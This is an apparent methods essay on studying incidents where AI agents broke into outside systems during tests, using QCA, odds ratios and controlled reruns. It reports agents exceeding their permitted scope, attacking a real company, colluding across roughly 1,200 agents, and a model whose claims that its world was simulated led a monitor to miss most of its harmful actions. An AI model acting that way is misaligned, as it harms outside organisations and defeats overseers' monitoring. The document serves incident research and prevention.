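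Selecting all the failures but only a few of the other runs makes consistency look much too high. Suppose a researcher counts AISI's ten runs as failures and asks whether using Mythos 5 was sufficient for failure. In the full set of 122 runs, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were failures, so the consistency is 0.21. A sample with all ten failures and two comparison runs for each would contain, on average, only about six of the 34 harmless Mythos 5 runs, which would raise the consistency to 9/15, or 0.60.

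The adjusted consistency proposed by De Souter and Baumgartner is 0.75 in both cases. It avoids most of this problem because it accounts for how common the outcome is in the sample. The researcher should use this measure and also report what share of all eligible runs with each combination ended in a break-in. That share will probably be small, so the formula would describe what distinguishes break-ins from other runs rather than what guarantees a break-in.

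### Conditions and coding rules

The incident reports suggest four conditions that the researcher could define before seeing the comparison runs:

| Condition | Coded as present if | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked task | The model could not complete the task within the test, or its instructions implied this | Test design, machine logs |
| False briefing | The instructions denied that the model had internet access | Instructions |
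| No stated limits | The instructions did not specify which systems the model could target | Instructions |
| No exit | The model had no working way to end the task early | Test software |

AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, and in some of its runs faulty instructions made the task seem impossible. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so a seemingly impossible task may matter only in combination with something else.

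Anthropic's published accounts give these codes for its four incidents:

| Model | Blocked task | False briefing | No stated limits | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal research model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | Unknown | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| Mythos 5 | Unknown | 1 | 1 | Unknown |

Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command for giving up did not work. The internal research model lost its target when the test software shut it down after 24 hours. Anthropic wrote in July that Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its target, and in September that it had attacked the target for most of the session without finding the hidden information. Anthropic is unsure whether Mythos 5's approach was the intended solution.

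Coders need a code for "unknown" because making them choose another code would hide these gaps. Before using it, they should ask the developer for the missing records. Sidhu and colleagues list the kinds that investigators need, including logs of an agent's actions, changes to its task or permissions, and records of who approved what. Meta has promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), so more information may also become available without a request.

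If some codes remain unknown, the researcher can repeat the analysis for every possible combination of their values. The four unknown codes in the table allow 2⁴ = 16 versions. Only a route that appears in all 16 does not depend on a guess. Ten unknown codes would allow 1,024 versions, which a computer could still handle, but the results would probably have little in common. A sensible rule, set in advance, would be to drop any condition that is unknown in more than a fifth of the cases.

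Two people should code every case independently without knowing its outcome, because a coder who knows that a model broke into a company may look harder for a fault in the test. A third person could cut off each failed run's transcript just before the break-in began, and cut off its comparison transcripts after the same number of actions, so that length does not reveal the outcome.

The researcher should publish how often the coders agreed before they discussed their differences. The percentage alone can be misleading when most cases have the same code. Suppose each coder marks "no stated limits" as present in 21 of the 24 cases, and they agree on 22. They would agree on about 78 per cent by chance, so the corrected agreement is:

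(0.92 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) = 0.62, using unrounded figures

This is much less impressive than 92 per cent. Most of the disagreement would also be about the few cases without the condition, which the analysis most needs for comparison.

### Can AI models do the coding?

A single run can contain about 2,000 actions, so using a language model to read the transcripts would save time, but there is little direct evidence on how well such models agree with people when coding incidents. MIT's test of severity ratings compared models with people, but the experts agreed so little with each other that they set an easy standard for the models to meet. Telukunta and colleagues measured agreement only between AI coders, which could share the same mistakes.

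Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders for its assessment. Its researchers read the outputs that the graders flagged but could not check every output. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is equally strict in both conditions can still detect a difference. Consistent strictness helps QCA less, because each wrong code can move a case to another row of the truth table.

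A model's written reasoning can also mislead an AI coder. Anthropic tested a monitor, based on another Claude model, that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1 per cent of actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed this reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. But in the incident with the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only when the reasoning was included.

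AI coders could therefore read each transcript twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it, and pass any differences in their codes to a person. The AI coders should come from a different developer than the model under study, and people should check their codes on a random sample that includes cases the AI coders found easy. With 24 cases, people can code everything themselves and use AI mainly to find the relevant passages.

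### What to decide before the analysis

The researcher should publish a dated plan before receiving the comparison runs. It would specify the outcome, conditions, coding rules, consistency threshold and robustness tests. Rubinson and Ragin expect researchers to revise their ideas as they learn about the cases, and a plan can allow for this. If the researcher adds a condition later, they should report the results with and without it.

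The plan should also specify what the software may assume about empty rows. It seems reasonable to assume that a blocked task, no stated limits and no exit make break-ins more likely. A false briefing could have either effect, so the plan should not assume a direction for it. A model told that everything is simulated may attack more freely, but one told that it has no internet access may be less likely to look for outside systems.

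For example, if runs with a blocked task, a false briefing and no stated limits ended in break-ins even with a working exit, the software could fill in the same result for otherwise identical runs without an exit, but not for those with a truthful briefing.

The results should include the conservative, intermediate and parsimonious solutions, every formula that fits equally well, and the truth table. Publishing the codes for each case would let readers try other choices, and the developers could remove the names of affected organisations. Researchers could then test the formula on incidents that come to light after the plan is published, which none of the accident studies did.

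### Rerunning the model with one change

AI developers can also test some causes directly. They can restart a model from a point in a recorded run, change one thing, and repeat this many times to see how the model behaves. Each copy of the model can start from the same record, and the developer can simulate the outside systems so that nobody gets hurt. Accident investigators can rarely do this. They cannot, for example, repeat a shipwreck with a larger crew, and a real crew would remember the first accident.

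Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 at points around its attack on the real company:

| Change | Reruns in which the model engaged with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

These figures include reruns in which the model only read information. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, probably because Opus 4.7 already recognised this and assumed it had permission. Evidence that it lacked permission made a large difference.

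All four original prompts lacked stated limits, so the incident records alone cannot show whether such limits matter, but reruns can. When Anthropic reran the incidents and reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the task's limits, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped immediately. This suggests that the coding rule for "no stated limits" is too simple, because an instruction at the start of a 2,000-action run may have little effect by the end.

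Anthropic also gave the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty if the test was broken. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun that started near the point where it found that its target was down. It gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of reruns that started near the later point where it considered whether the internet was real. An exit therefore seems to help most if the model has it before it starts looking for other targets.

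Reruns can also fill empty rows in the truth table. Four conditions make 16 combinations, so running each combination 50 times would take 800 runs. If 30 per cent of the runs for one combination ended in a simulated break-in, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so 800 full runs would take at least 8,000 hours of model time, though many could run in parallel.

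Developers can also repeat part of a model's training. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same intermediate stage but received more varied training in respecting boundaries. Both were scored from 1 to 10 on how readily they explained away inconvenient evidence, with higher scores meaning more readily. The version with more varied training averaged about 2.8, and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This kind of cause would be hard to find by comparing incidents, because models' training differs in many ways.

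Reruns have important limits:

- A run restarted halfway through still contains the model's earlier actions, which may influence what it does next.
- Simulated systems may respond differently from the real ones.
- When a model in a simulation concludes that nothing is real, it is correct. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of the runs in one simulated exercise, but in all of those runs it expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake.
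- A rerun shows what a change does to one model in one situation. It does not show how often real tests have a blocked task or a false briefing.

The simulation problem is especially serious here because the question is how models behave when the targets are real. A developer cannot responsibly solve it by connecting the tests to real companies again.

### When another method is better

A detailed study of one incident is better than a configurational study when the incident is unlike any other. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Coding all this as one row of zeros and ones would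 discard nearly everything of interest. METR also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. A researcher who coded the transcripts without investigating the incident might have missed this.

If there are many records and the question is how much one condition raises the risk, a case-control study is better. It compares how common the condition is among failures and among other runs. The usual measure is the *odds ratio*, which for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests is:

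(9 ÷ 34) ÷ (1 ÷ 78) = 20.6

Nine Mythos 5 runs had unauthorised actions and 34 did not. Among the other runs, one did and 78 did not. The odds of unauthorised action were therefore about 21 times as high with Mythos 5. Unlike ordinary consistency, this odds ratio would stay at about 21 on average if the researcher sampled only some of the harmless runs, such as two for each failure.

With only one failure among the other models, the estimate is very uncertain. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. A developer with thousands of eligible runs and several dozen independent failures could get a much better estimate and use statistical models to test a few combinations.

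Controlled reruns are better when developers can change the suspected cause, such as the wording of the instructions. All four conditions in the proposed study are of this kind, so the developers should rerun any combination the study finds before treating it as a cause. The study could still show which combinations occurred in real tests and are worth rerunning.

QCA would be more useful for questions that rerunning a model can't answer, such as why two companies each assumed that the other had disconnected the internet. For example, a study could compare 20 testing programmes, some of which had a break-in, by whether anyone checked the network before the tests, whether the developer or an outside firm ran the tests, and whether someone watched them live.
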